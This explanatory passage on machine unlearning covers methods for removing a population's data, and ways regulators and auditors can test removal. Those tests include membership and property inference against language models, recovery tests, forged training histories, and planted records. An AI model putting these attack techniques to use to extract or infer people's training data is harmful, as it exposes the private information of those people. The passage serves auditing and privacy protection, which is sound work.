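A newer method, RELOAD, also worked with very short lists, though its designers had another problem in mind as well. A company normally has to keep the records it must delete until it has finished unlearning, sometimes for months. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, avoid this by saving one gradient at the end of training, summed over all the records. Because gradients add up, the company can later calculate

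∇L(F) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(R)

where D is the full data, F the forget set and R the retain set, and each L is a sum over records instead of an average. In the commuting example, the model is the average, 40 minutes, and the gradients of all five commuters add up to 0. Those of the four who stay add up to 2 × (30 + 20 + 10 + 0) = 120. The difference is −120, which is the fifth commuter's gradient, although the company no longer has that commuter's time.

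RELOAD takes one gradient ascent step using this difference, resets the weights that seem most closely tied to the forgotten records, and trains the model on the retain set until it stops improving. When Newatia and colleagues used RELOAD to remove a random 10 percent of a set of small pictures, the model's accuracy on the removed pictures was within 0.3 percentage points of the retrained model's. For six other methods, the gap was 13 to 74 points.

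They also repeated the white-patch test with 100 patched pictures. RELOAD reached high accuracy on these pictures at every value of γ, even at 0.1, where the list contained only 10 of them. This is surprising, because the last stage trains on data that still include the other 90. Perhaps the reset breaks the link between patch and label, and the last stage doesn't rebuild it. The result is weak evidence about removing people's records, because all 100 pictures carried the same patch. Any 10 of them are enough to identify what must be removed, whereas 10 residents' records reveal very little about the other residents' records.

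Unlearning without the forget set still requires the company to search for residents' records, because the method needs the retain set, and the company can't assemble that until it has decided which records concern residents. Radić and colleagues studied the reverse, a forget-only setting. RELOAD lets the company delete the stored records earlier. A company that saved no gradient during training could compute one when the order arrives, before deleting anything. The saved gradient has one number for each weight, and someone might try to reconstruct records from it. Newatia and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, since known attacks need details such as the batch size and mostly recover unrecognisable images, but they don't claim it is impossible.

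The same subtraction works if the company edits records instead of deleting them, for example by cropping residents out of wedding photographs. The company then subtracts the gradient of the cropped photographs from the gradient of the originals.

The version for language models needs a list of prompts about the people to forget, so the company has to know who they are. Newatia and colleagues tested it on a model with 7 billion weights, and it worked when they removed 1 percent of TOFU's invented authors. At 5 and 10 percent, the model still forgot the authors, but its usefulness score fell by 0.29 and 0.34. They suspect that the method needs at least as many retained examples as prompts, and they could use no more than 195 retained examples. An order covering 2 million records would need far more.

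### Partial and rewritten records

A list can also name the right records but hold poor copies of them. The company may have kept only extracts of some web pages, or summaries of posts it has since deleted. In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this by damaging the forget records before unlearning. In some runs they masked a random share of the tokens in each record, and in others they had a language model rewrite each record while keeping its meaning.

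Damage to the records made little difference. Before unlearning, one model answered 63.9 percent of a set of questions about hazardous biology correctly. Unlearning reduced this to 32.3 percent with intact records, 33.8 percent with 30 percent of the tokens missing, and 31.4 percent with rewritten records. When more than 30 percent of the tokens were missing, unlearning became noticeably less effective. Wang and colleagues attribute the robustness to a small number of important words, most of which remain after masking or rewriting. Unlearning with only those words worked about as well as using the full records.

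A second test, on the Harry Potter books, was less reassuring about privacy. Wang and colleagues found that the model almost completely stopped reproducing passages, whichever version of the records they used. They also scored how easily someone could tell that the books had been in the training data, with 0 as the ideal. Unlearning with intact records moved the score from −57.5 to −42.1, but unlearning with rewritten records moved it only to −53.4.

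These findings support using extracts or summaries when the original records are gone, but they do not justify accepting a low γ. Every record in the tests was still present in some form, and masking 30 percent of each one left most of its important words. A search that misses 30 percent of residents misses every word of many people's records. The tests also removed knowledge of a subject, where one article often repeats what another contains, whereas a resident's address is unlikely to appear in her neighbour's posts.

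### Removing a population's statistical imprint

Another approach doesn't try to delete every record. *Distributional unlearning* treats the population as a probability distribution, and deletes the records that do most to make the training data resemble it. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, set two thresholds:

KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α  (removal)

KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε  (preservation)

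- p₁ is the distribution of the population's records, p₂ that of everyone else's, and p that of the data after deletion.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. KL(a ‖ b) measures how badly b predicts data drawn from a, and is zero when the two are identical.
- α is the minimum distance from the population, and ε the maximum distance from everyone else. This ε is unrelated to the one in (ε, δ)-unlearning.

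Suppose a company has 1,000 posts by residents and 1,000 by other people, and scores each post on how strongly it uses the local dialect. Residents' scores average 2 and the others' average 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the company models whatever data remain as a bell curve with the same standard deviation, each divergence is half the squared difference between the averages.

| Deletion | Resident posts left | Average score | Distance from residents | Distance from others |
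|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 750 resident posts at random | 250 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 500 resident posts with the highest scores | 500 | 0.4 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| All resident posts | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

With α = 1.28 and ε = 0.08, the company can meet both thresholds by deleting either the 500 posts with the strongest dialect or 750 at random. For a distance greater than 2 from the residents, it would have to bring the average below zero by also deleting other people's posts that use the dialect. At a distance of 4.5 from the residents, the distance from everyone else would be 0.5.

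In experiments, Allouah and colleagues measured how many records they had to delete to halve a model's performance on the unwanted group. For pictures of cats, they had to delete 80 percent when choosing at random and 50 percent when choosing selectively. The figures were 90 and 75 percent for spam messages, and 100 and 85 percent for profane comments. The largest reduction, from 65 to 18 percent, came from artificial data in which the two groups overlapped heavily. On real data, then, the company would still have to delete at least half the population's records.

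In *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, Pandey and Kulkarni (2026) replace the two divergences with a test that is easier to interpret, which measures how well an observer could tell the edited data from each group. In the dialect example, an observer who sees one score, equally likely to come from a resident or from the edited data, could guess the source correctly at most 79 percent of the time. When the choice is between other people's scores and the edited data, the figure is 58 percent. Before any deletion, both figures are 69 percent. Pandey and Kulkarni also prove, for several families of distributions, that neither random nor selective deletion achieves the best theoretically possible trade-off.

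### Why this may not satisfy an order

Both partial deletions in the table meet the thresholds α and ε, but an order about each person's data would require a very different assessment. The method that Allouah and colleagues consider more efficient leaves twice as many resident posts in use. Those posts read like everybody else's, but one of them may contain a resident's phone number.

Allouah and colleagues say their method would help with, for example, a GDPR demand to remove several users' posts. But Article 17 gives each person the right to erasure, regardless of how distinctive their data are. The same is true of the British Columbia order. A "best efforts" standard may excuse a company that can't find a resident's picture, but it would hardly excuse one that finds the picture but keeps it because it looks typical.

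The removal threshold could also hurt the people whom the order protects. Allouah and colleagues prove that a model retrained on the edited data will do worse on the unwanted group by at least α minus an amount that reflects how much the groups' inputs alone differ. This is desirable when the unwanted data is spam, but when it comes from residents, it could mean a speech recogniser that understands them less well, which ordinary unlearning doesn't aim for. If the groups differ only in their inputs, the amount subtracted can be as large as α, in which case the result doesn't guarantee any drop in performance.

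The approach is more useful for judging what a search has missed. A text search based on dialect and place names tends to miss residents whose posts contain little of either, so those posts may account for less than their share of the population's effect on the model. This isn't a safe assumption for photographs, because the search can easily miss a portrait without a geotag, yet a face network learns as much from it as from a tagged one.

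### Removing the wrong people's records

The 980,000 wrongly flagged records come disproportionately from people who resemble residents on the proxies, such as people just across the border, former residents, and journalists who write about the territory. Each of them probably loses little when a company drops a post from its training data, and some might be glad of it. The greater risk is that the model gets worse for a whole group.

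Suppose 1.5 million of the other records come from a community across the border that speaks the same dialect, and the search flags 600,000 of them. The search's error rate over all non-resident records is still 1 percent, but this community loses 40 percent of its records. If the model's accuracy on the community then falls from 90 to 80 percent, its average accuracy on all non-residents falls by only about 0.15 percentage points. The company would probably overlook the damage unless it tested that community separately.

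Comparing the model with a retrained one would not reveal wrongly flagged records if the company uses the same faulty list for both. Those records are then missing from the retrained model's data too, so the two models can give similar results while both serve the community badly.

Gradient ascent may do more harm here than retraining, because it raises the model's error on wrongly flagged records, while retraining only leaves them out. If a company tries to spare the similar community across the border, it may also remove less of what the model learned from residents. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) describes a two-stage method for making an image classifier forget one narrow class, such as bees, while it still recognises similar ones. When the first stage also protected the most similar classes, the classifier forgot the target class less well, and accuracy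 on the forgotten training pictures rose to 7.1 percent.

A forget set can also contain records that were never in the training data. For example, a resident might submit posts that the company never collected. *Confess What You Know* found that gradient ascent on such records causes most of the damage to what the model should keep, so the company should first check each submission against its training data.

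Reviewing a random sample of the flagged records would show which groups the search tends to mistake for residents. The company could then train two small models, one without any of the flagged records and one with the wrongly flagged records from the sample put back, and compare them on each of those groups. It has to do this before it deletes the flagged records, because the second model is trained on some of them.

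## Testing whether the data's influence is gone

Suppose the company runs one of these methods and reports that the residents' records no longer influence its model. How well anyone can check that claim depends on what they can access.

| Who checks | What they have | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The data, the old and new weights, and the training code | Compare the new model with a retrained reference, at least on a small scale |
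| An auditor | Temporary access to all of these | Choose the test records, and repeat training and removal on a small scale |
| A regulator with only the running system | The system's answers, sometimes with probabilities | Score records it already holds, or study the text that the system generates |

Most tests require the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a text. Many chatbots return only the finished text, so the regulator may have to order the company to supply the probabilities.

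Xue and colleagues divide the tests into those of a model's behaviour and those of its weights. They cite a case in which a model passed one test of removal and failed another, so a company could publish only the results that suit it. A regulator can prevent this by choosing the tests before the company runs any. The company also controls the system's answers, so passing a test of those answers doesn't show that anything changed inside the model. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, got more reliable results by comparing how the old and new models respond internally to the removed records, with retained records as controls. That comparison needs the old model, so the company should keep a restricted copy until the checks are over.

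### Testing one record

*Membership inference* guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. For a language model, it has three steps:

1. The tester runs the record through the model and calculates a score, such as the average log probability of its words. Models usually give higher scores to text they have trained on.
2. Some text scores highly in any model, such as "Happy birthday, Mum!" The tester therefore trains *reference models* on similar data, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's scores the target model's score resembles.
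3. The tester sets a threshold, often so that only 1 percent of never-used records exceed it. Any record above the threshold counts as training data.

Researchers often summarise the result as an AUC, the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record the model never saw. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran an unusually compute-intensive version of this test. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for each test. When the target model was trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to its size, which is close to how companies usually train, the AUC stayed below 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.553. The test worked better with other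 training set-ups. For a model with 140 million weights, the AUC reached 0.753 after one pass through a smaller dataset of about 1 million examples, and 0.797 after ten passes through a dataset of the usual size.

For many individual records, the test's result could also change if the researchers trained again with another random seed. Of the 1,000 records that the test rated most likely to be training data, 287 had not been used in training.

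Tests that need less computation do no better on larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data and up to 32 billion weights. The best had an average AUC of 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also reports limited success on the pretraining data of two open model families.

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment that controlled which documents were in the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched on source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to add to the training data. As the reference, they used the developer's own model, which was trained on the same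 data without the additions.

No outsider would have such a good reference model. Even with it, the AUC was 0.767 for documents that the model saw once, and the test identified only 3.8 percent of them when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1 percent of unused documents. Without any reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of the 0.5 expected from guessing.

If such a test doesn't flag a resident's record, the resident has learned almost nothing, because the test would miss about 96 percent of records that were still in the training data. A positive result can also be weak evidence. If 2 percent of the records screened had been in the training data, only about 7 percent of those flagged would have been in it.

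Some records are much easier to test. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues detected 52 percent of short posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Repetition also helped. The test detected 6 percent of scientific papers that the model was trained on once and 79 percent of those it was trained on eight times, though the second figure comes from only about 100 pairs. A resident's post that dozens of websites copied may therefore be testable on its own.

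The same experiment is relevant to a company that might argue that later training has already removed the records' influence. After all the steps that turn the model into a chatbot, 89 percent of the average effect remained. More pretraining weakened it further. Documents from early in the 50-billion-token run kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end.

### The people an average hides

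Suppose removal works for all but 20,000 of the territory's 2 million records, mostly those of people with unusual names or rare circumstances. A test flags half of those 20,000 and 1 percent of all other records, including records the company never used. Overall, it flags 1.49 percent of the residents' records. That average looks harmless next to the 1 percent rate for unused records, even though the test flagged 10,000 of the records for which removal failed.

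Researchers usually test an unlearning method by removing a random sample of the training data, which will contain few records from a minority population. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, using emails from the energy company Enron. Among the phone numbers in those emails, Houston's area code appears 135,307 times and Allentown, Pennsylvania's appears once. An area code is only a rough guide to someone's location because it reflects where they got their number.

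They trained models on the emails and then removed 1 percent of the training data in three different ways. The first forget set was a random sample. The second contained the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one, and the third contained real emails with rare area codes. They measured what remained as

leakage = (AUC for the unlearned model − AUC for the retrained reference) / AUC for the retrained reference

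where each AUC reflects how well a test can tell the removed records from records that neither model saw. The ideal is zero. A positive value means that traces remain. A negative value means that the model finds the removed records more surprising than the retrained reference does, as gradient ascent can cause. That is also a failure, because someone could use it to work out whose records the company removed.

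The table gives results from one of their three membership tests on GPT-2, a small language model.

| Unlearning method | Random emails | Same emails, rarest area code | Real emails, rare area codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| Gradient ascent with repair | 0.183 | 0.271 | 0.327 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
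| Training and unlearning with noise | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.157 |

The emails in the first two columns differ only in the area code, so the rarity of the code must explain the gap. Retraining the last layers appears to leave almost no leakage on random emails, but it leaves more than four times as much on the rare ones. Wei and colleagues found that the usual evaluation understated leakage for minorities by at least 20 percent in most cases across their datasets, models and tests.

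The pattern was less regular on Llama-2, a larger model, where gradient ascent pushed the random emails further below zero (−0.562) than the rare ones (−0.464). Training also made five passes over the emails, which probably caused more memorisation than a single pass would.

Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the worst of the three results. For an order to remove a population's data, the tester could report results separately for each town, language and type of record, and for the records the original model memorised most. A territory with 2 percent of the training data isn't rare in their sense, but one of its villages may be.

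### Testing the population as a whole

A test too weak to judge one record can still give a clear answer about thousands. Suppose removal leaves the residents' scores 0.05 standard deviations too high on average. If a tester compares one resident's record with one control record, the resident's will score higher only 51.4 percent of the time. With n records in each group, the strength of the evidence is

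z = shift / √(2/n) = 0.05 / √(2/10,000) ≈ 3.5

for 10,000 residents' records and 10,000 controls. Here z compares the difference with the size of difference that chance typically produces. Chance alone would give a z this high about once in 5,000 tests. With 1,000 records in each group, z would be only 1.1, which could easily be chance.

The formula assumes independent records. If the 10,000 records in each group come from 500 people with 20 records each, and scores for the same person have a correlation of 0.1, z falls to about 2.1. A tester should therefore recruit more people before collecting more records from each.

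Banaei and colleagues measured how few documents a group test can work with. With their near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that one document in each pair had been in the training data, at a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs with a separately trained reference and 87 with an earlier published version of the model.

Those figures apply to documents that nobody had tried to remove. The number of pairs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so if removal eliminated 90 percent of the effect, the tester would need about 1,200 to detect the rest.

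The main weakness of the population test is that residents' records may differ from the controls by 0.05 standard deviations for reasons unrelated to training on them. Residents may write shorter posts, or write more often about topics that are easier for the model to predict. In the controlled experiment, training on some scientific papers also made untrained papers from the same website more predictable. This side effect raised the average log probability per token by 0.042, while training on a paper itself added only 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test falsely identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials.

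A larger sample doesn't fix this, and makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. In the worked example, the company lawfully keeps posts from people across the border who speak the same dialect. Those posts will make residents' posts more predictable even after perfect removal.

The best controls are probably other records by residents, from the same websites and years, that the company never collected. The tester has to verify residency for both groups, because mistakes can make removed data look as if it still influences the model. If 10 percent of the people in the "resident" group live elsewhere, the company may have rightly kept their records. If each kept record scores half a standard deviation higher, the group's average rises by 0.05 standard deviations, even though the company removed all the residents' data.

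A tester can check the controls with a classifier that is given only the text. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, a difference in scores may have nothing to do with training. Both Shi and colleagues and *CheckMIABench* report that their datasets pass this check. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some membership tests moved by as much as 0.42.

As another safeguard, testers can score both groups with a reference model that was not trained on the residents' records, then subtract any gap it shows from the gap in the model being tested. The company's own retrained model is a poor reference because its training data still includes any residents' records that the search missed.

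The tester should start with people whose residency is known from a source other than the company's forget set, and test all of their records that were in the original training data. Testing records from the forget set would show only whether the company removed the records it found. If the company's search had a recall of 80 percent, a fifth of the residents' records are still in use. If each of those scores half a standard deviation higher, the average rises by 0.1 standard deviations and z is about 7, even if the company removed the other records perfectly. Separate results for found and missed records would show whether the search or the unlearning failed.

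A test that finds no difference can still miss a small one. With 10,000 records in each group, a measured shift of zero is compatible with a true shift of up to about 0.028 standard deviations in either direction. The company can report that limit, and the regulator has to decide whether it is small enough.

### Estimating the group's share of the training data

*Property inference*, also called distribution inference, estimates what share of a model's training data has some property, without needing a list of residents' records. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, point out the basic difficulty that models are meant to learn statistical properties of data.

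Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, tried to estimate the share of female patients in conversations between patients and doctors. They fine-tuned language models on the conversations and used two methods:

- The first needs only queries. The tester gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", lets it generate many conversations, and counts how many have a female patient.
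- The second needs similar data and knowledge of how the company trained the model. The tester trains other models on data with known shares of women, records how often certain words appear in their output, and learns to predict the share from those frequencies.

Both methods worked, each in different settings. The first needs only queries to the model, so a regulator could use it without the company's help. Lacking the model's weights may not be much of a disadvantage, since *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) reports that in most settings its query-based method beat the best weight-based method known at the time. It also reports that defences designed to protect individual records did not hide the properties of a whole group.

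In the worked example, the tester would need to recognise residents in generated text very accurately to tell whether their share had fallen from 2 percent to zero or only to the 0.4 percent that the strict search leaves behind. A classifier that wrongly labels 1 percent of other people's text as residents' will give a share of about 1 percent even for a model trained without any residents' posts. The target also shouldn't be zero, because a reference model retrained without their data may still learn to write like a resident from other people's data.

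A low estimate is weak evidence of removal. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) shows that further training can move the estimated share towards a chosen value while the original training data stay the same. An estimate well above the retrained reference model's is more informative, since it suggests that the company has not removed everything.

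### Looking beneath the model's answers

Some unlearning methods stop a model from giving an answer but leave much of the knowledge in its weights. A recovery test checks for this by briefly training a copy of the model on the removed records and measuring how quickly it relearns them. A reference model retrained without those records should get the same brief training for comparison, because any model learns records quickly if they resemble what it already knows.

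The test is more convincing if the tester trains the model briefly on half of the removed records and asks it about the other half. If the model then gives a street address that appears in the second half but not in the first half or the retained data, the brief training can't have supplied it, so it must still have been in the weights. The tester needs the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model, so a regulator who can only query the running system can't run this test.

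Another test changes the removed records slightly, which can reveal influence that a test on the original records would miss. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) altered pictures from the forget set by amounts too small for a person to notice. The unlearned image classifiers still recognised some of these pictures when a retrained model did not, which they call *residual knowledge*. On CIFAR-10, this affected more than 7 percent of the forget set.

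A regulator shouldn't demand that an approximately unlearned model agree perfectly with a retrained one. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the two will almost inevitably disagree on some slightly altered inputs. They also describe a way to fine-tune a model so that it stops recognising altered pictures from the forget set. This fine-tuning may remove real traces of the data, but a company could also use it to pass one known test. It would therefore be sensible to keep some tests secret until the company has submitted its model.

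An auditor who can repeat both training and removal can test the removal method itself. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, divide a pool of records into batches and choose half of the batches at random. They train a model on the chosen batches and the retained data, remove the chosen batches with the method under test, and then guess from the resulting model which batches were chosen. If removal is perfect, their guesses should be no better than chance. They repeat this many times and convert their success rate into a minimum value for ε in the (ε, δ) guarantee.

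The minimum ε was often above 50 or 60 for methods without proofs, such as gradient ascent and further training on the retain set. An ε of 50 lets the probability of an outcome differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so it gives no useful guarantee. Two methods with proofs had very small minimums, consistent with their guarantees. One was the noisy method of Koloskova and colleagues described earlier. Koloskova also helped write the audit, but its code is public, so anyone can repeat it.

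This kind of audit can only disprove a guarantee, because a low minimum may mean either that removal worked or that the auditor guessed badly. The experiments used small images and Shakespeare's text. An auditor could hardly retrain a large language model dozens of times, so the realistic option is to audit the method on a small model. That leaves open whether the method works as well on the large one.

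### Why weights alone cannot prove removal

These tests all look for traces of the data, so a company that passes them has shown only that nobody found any. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the company can't prove removal by presenting its weights either, because different datasets can produce the same weights.

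In the commuting example, the average of the five times is 40 minutes, and one of the commuters takes exactly that long. If that commuter asks for removal, the average of the other four is still 40. The model is the same number whether or not it was trained on that commuter's time, so no one can tell from it whether the company did anything.

Each training step in a neural network depends on the average gradient of a batch of records, and two different batches can have almost the same average gradient. Thudi and colleagues used this to construct alternative training histories for standard image models. These histories left out certain records but led to nearly the same weights. A company could in principle leave its model unchanged and present such a history as evidence that it had never used the residents' records. Thudi and colleagues conclude that whether a model has unlearned data depends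 on the procedure used, and that a company can only show that it ran a suitable procedure correctly, under outside inspection.

Later work disputes how practical such a deception would be. Repeating a training step on different hardware gives a slightly different result because of rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these differences and found that the errors in false histories were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an inspector who allows only for normal rounding would catch them.

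Baluta and others argue that an inspector should accept no error at all, since the same hardware and software can reproduce a training step exactly. Suliman and colleagues consider this too strict when the original machines are no longer available. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that datasets able to reproduce nearly the same training step are rare among all possible datasets. The proof covers only a single step, and someone who knows how to search might still find such a dataset easily. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding an exact match is infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved it.

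These replies make a detailed training history more trustworthy. They don't help a company that offers only its final weights, because an inspector has no training steps to repeat.

### Training logs, cryptographic proofs and planted records

A *training log* records the batches, the settings and the intermediate weights. An inspector picks some steps, repeats them and checks that the results match the log. The log has to start from random weights, or the company could begin with a model that had already learned from the residents' records. Logs therefore suit retraining better than a quick repair, which starts from the trained model. A log of gradient ascent would show that the company had carried out the steps, but not that the steps had removed the data's influence.

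Keeping a log takes planning and storage. At two bytes per weight, each saved copy of a model with 1 billion weights takes 2 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies take 2 terabytes. The inspector also has to see the batches, which contain the personal data of people the order doesn't cover.

When an order covers a whole population, the larger problem is that a log lists records without showing whom they concern. If the company retrains on the 97.4 million records left by the strict search, an accurate log will include 400,000 residents' records. An inspector could reproduce every step without noticing them. The log is useful only if someone also checks the retained data for missed residents.

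A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method that lets a company show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. An inspector could then check the work without seeing personal data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies this method to unlearning and also aims to resist false training histories. Such a proof doesn't check that the company's list of records is correct. The regulator would also need to confirm that the model in the proof is the one customers are using.

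*Planted records* test the search and the removal together. Before training, a regulator could write pairs of similar posts by invented residents and flip a coin to choose which post in each pair to publish where the company is likely to collect it, keeping the other secret. After removal, the regulator compares the average scores of the published and secret posts. Because the choice was random, any difference beyond chance must come from the published posts' presence in the training data. The regulator therefore doesn't have to find comparable controls. Publishing each post in several places would make the test more sensitive, but the model would then memorise those posts more strongly than most residents' records.

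Planting has to happen before training, so it comes too late for a model already under an order. It can also mislead if the company recognises the planted posts and takes special care to remove them. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest company can cheat a related scheme.

If every invented resident mentions a home town in their posts, the company's search will look better than it is. If none leaves a clue to where they live, no search could find them, and a company under a "best efforts" order could fairly object. The regulator would do better to copy the mix of clues in real residents' posts and report the results separately for each kind of clue.

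## What the model can still do after removal

After a company says it has removed a resident's records, its model may still recognise her face or write in her dialect. This *leftover capability* may mean that the removal failed to erase her records' influence, in which case the company has more work to do. But the model may also be able to learn the same ability from the retained data alone, in which case even a perfect removal would have left it in place.

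The retrained reference tells the two apart. For any task that the company can score,

leftover capability = (S_unlearned − S_reference) + (S_reference − S_chance)

- S_unlearned is the score of the model after removal, S_reference that of the retrained reference, and S_chance that of random guessing.
- The first bracket is influence that the removal failed to erase. If it is negative, the removal damaged the model more than leaving the records out of training would have.
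- The second bracket is ability that the retained data support anyway.

Yoon and colleagues apply this reasoning to what they call *derived capabilities*, which are skills that a model gains from the forget set but can use beyond it. In their example, a company trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematics problems. After attempted unlearning, the model may refuse to answer those problems but still be better at new ones because it trained on the solutions. The test should therefore use new problems and compare the result with the reference. Similarly, a test of whether a model has lost a local dialect should use new sentences as well as the deleted posts.

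If the search missed some residents' records, the reference model was still trained on them, so its score is too high and the first bracket is too small.

### A face network that never saw the residents

Training a face network adjusts its weights so that vectors for pictures of the same person point in similar directions and vectors for different people point in different directions. With enough people in the training data, the network learns which features of a face stay the same when the light, angle or expression changes. It can then use those features to match pictures of someone who was not in the training data.

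*Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on pictures of 100,000 people, then tested it on those people and on others who were not in the training data. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (Dulhanty and Wong, 2020) ran a similar test on ArcFace, a widely used open-source network trained on pictures of about 93,000 people.

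| Task | People in the training data | People not in it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that a picture shows a particular person, with 1 false match in 10,000 (Öztürk and colleagues) | 100% | 98.8% |
| Find a person among about 53,000, with 1 false match in 10,000 searches (Öztürk and colleagues) | 90.2% | 74.4% |
| The same search, with 1 false match in 100 searches (Öztürk and colleagues) | 97.9% | 88.9% |
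| Rank the right picture first among a million others (Dulhanty and Wong) | 79.7% | 75.7% |

A network retrained without data from a province's residents should score close to the right-hand column on them, so most of a model's ability to find them would remain even after a perfect removal. If ArcFace still ranked residents first 79 percent of the time after unlearning, and a retrained network did so 76 percent of the time, only 3 percentage points would come from influence the company had failed to erase.

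Training on a person's data adds about 1 point in one-to-one matching (first row) and 16 in the strict search (second row). A company that tests only one-to-one matching will therefore hardly be able to detect leftover influence, and a regulator would learn more from the strict search.

Both studies compare people in the training data with different people who were left out, and the training data presumably included many people who looked like those left out. This is a reasonable approximation of removing a province's data, because its residents look much like people elsewhere. Removing everyone from an ethnic group that rarely appears in the rest of the data could well reduce the model's performance more.

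### Knowledge that other records share

Facts can also survive removal if they appear in the retained data. If a resident posted that a bridge had closed in March, a retained page may mention the closure too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test how well unlearning methods handle this overlap.

The researchers invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear in no other. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on all five documents, then tried nine methods of removing one. For the reference, they fine-tuned the same starting model on only the other four. The table shows how closely the models' answers to questions about the professors matched the correct ones, with 100 as a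 perfect match.

| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained reference | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 |
| Gradient ascent on memorised text, then task arithmetic | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 |

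The reference lost almost all the facts found only in the removed document and kept almost all the facts repeated in the other documents. All nine methods fell short on both, scoring between 24.3 and 55.1 on the facts they should have removed and between 33.5 and 74.0 on the shared facts they should have kept. Most of them did make the model copy less of the removed document's wording, so they would have looked successful if tested only for copied sentences.

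Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score in the last column fell below 70, so every method had to lose something there. But most methods lost proportionally more on the shared facts, which the stopping rule doesn't explain. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning fell much less, by 12 percent at most, so a company that ran only those tests could miss the damage to shared facts.

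Some of what a model learned from a population's data can also be learned from data outside the order. This shared knowledge might include local history, ferry routes and much of the dialect. If removal erases it, the model serves residents and visitors worse, and the company loses knowledge it could have kept. How much is shared depends on the order's scope. If an order covers only what residents posted themselves, a newspaper's report of a resident's prize stays in the training data, and a correctly retrained model may still be able to answer questions about the prize.

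A regulator who treats every correct answer as a failure would encourage this damage. A model that refuses all questions about the territory would pass, even though a retrained reference model would answer many of them. Yoon and colleagues point out that researchers make the same mistake. The TOFU benchmark includes a retrained reference, but several later studies leave it out and measure only how rarely the model reproduces the expected answers.

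### Removing data and preventing outputs

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and preventing certain outputs are different aims, and that achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

Models generalise from the data that remains, so removing data doesn't prevent them from producing similar content. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures include people's own photographs of the character. Similarly, if a user gives a language model a woman's age, address and other details, the model may guess her illness from what it learned about similar people, even after the company has removed all her records.

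Preventing outputs doesn't remove data either, since a resident's posts may still affect how a chatbot writes after it stops giving out her address.

Which aim matters depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that the company used her data without consent, removal may be enough, even if the model can still guess things about her from data that other people agreed to supply. If she objects to strangers learning about her illness, the company has to control the model's outputs. The law may also treat the guess itself as her personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that California's privacy regulators count inferred information as personal when a company uses it to build a profile of someone.

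Later researchers have mostly accepted this distinction but disagree about what to do with it. *SoK* argues for suppression on practical grounds. True removal often means changing all the weights, which is hard at scale and may harm the model, and nobody can easily guarantee that it is complete. Yoon and colleagues agree that not answering is often enough when the goal is to control what users see, but they don't count it as unlearning.

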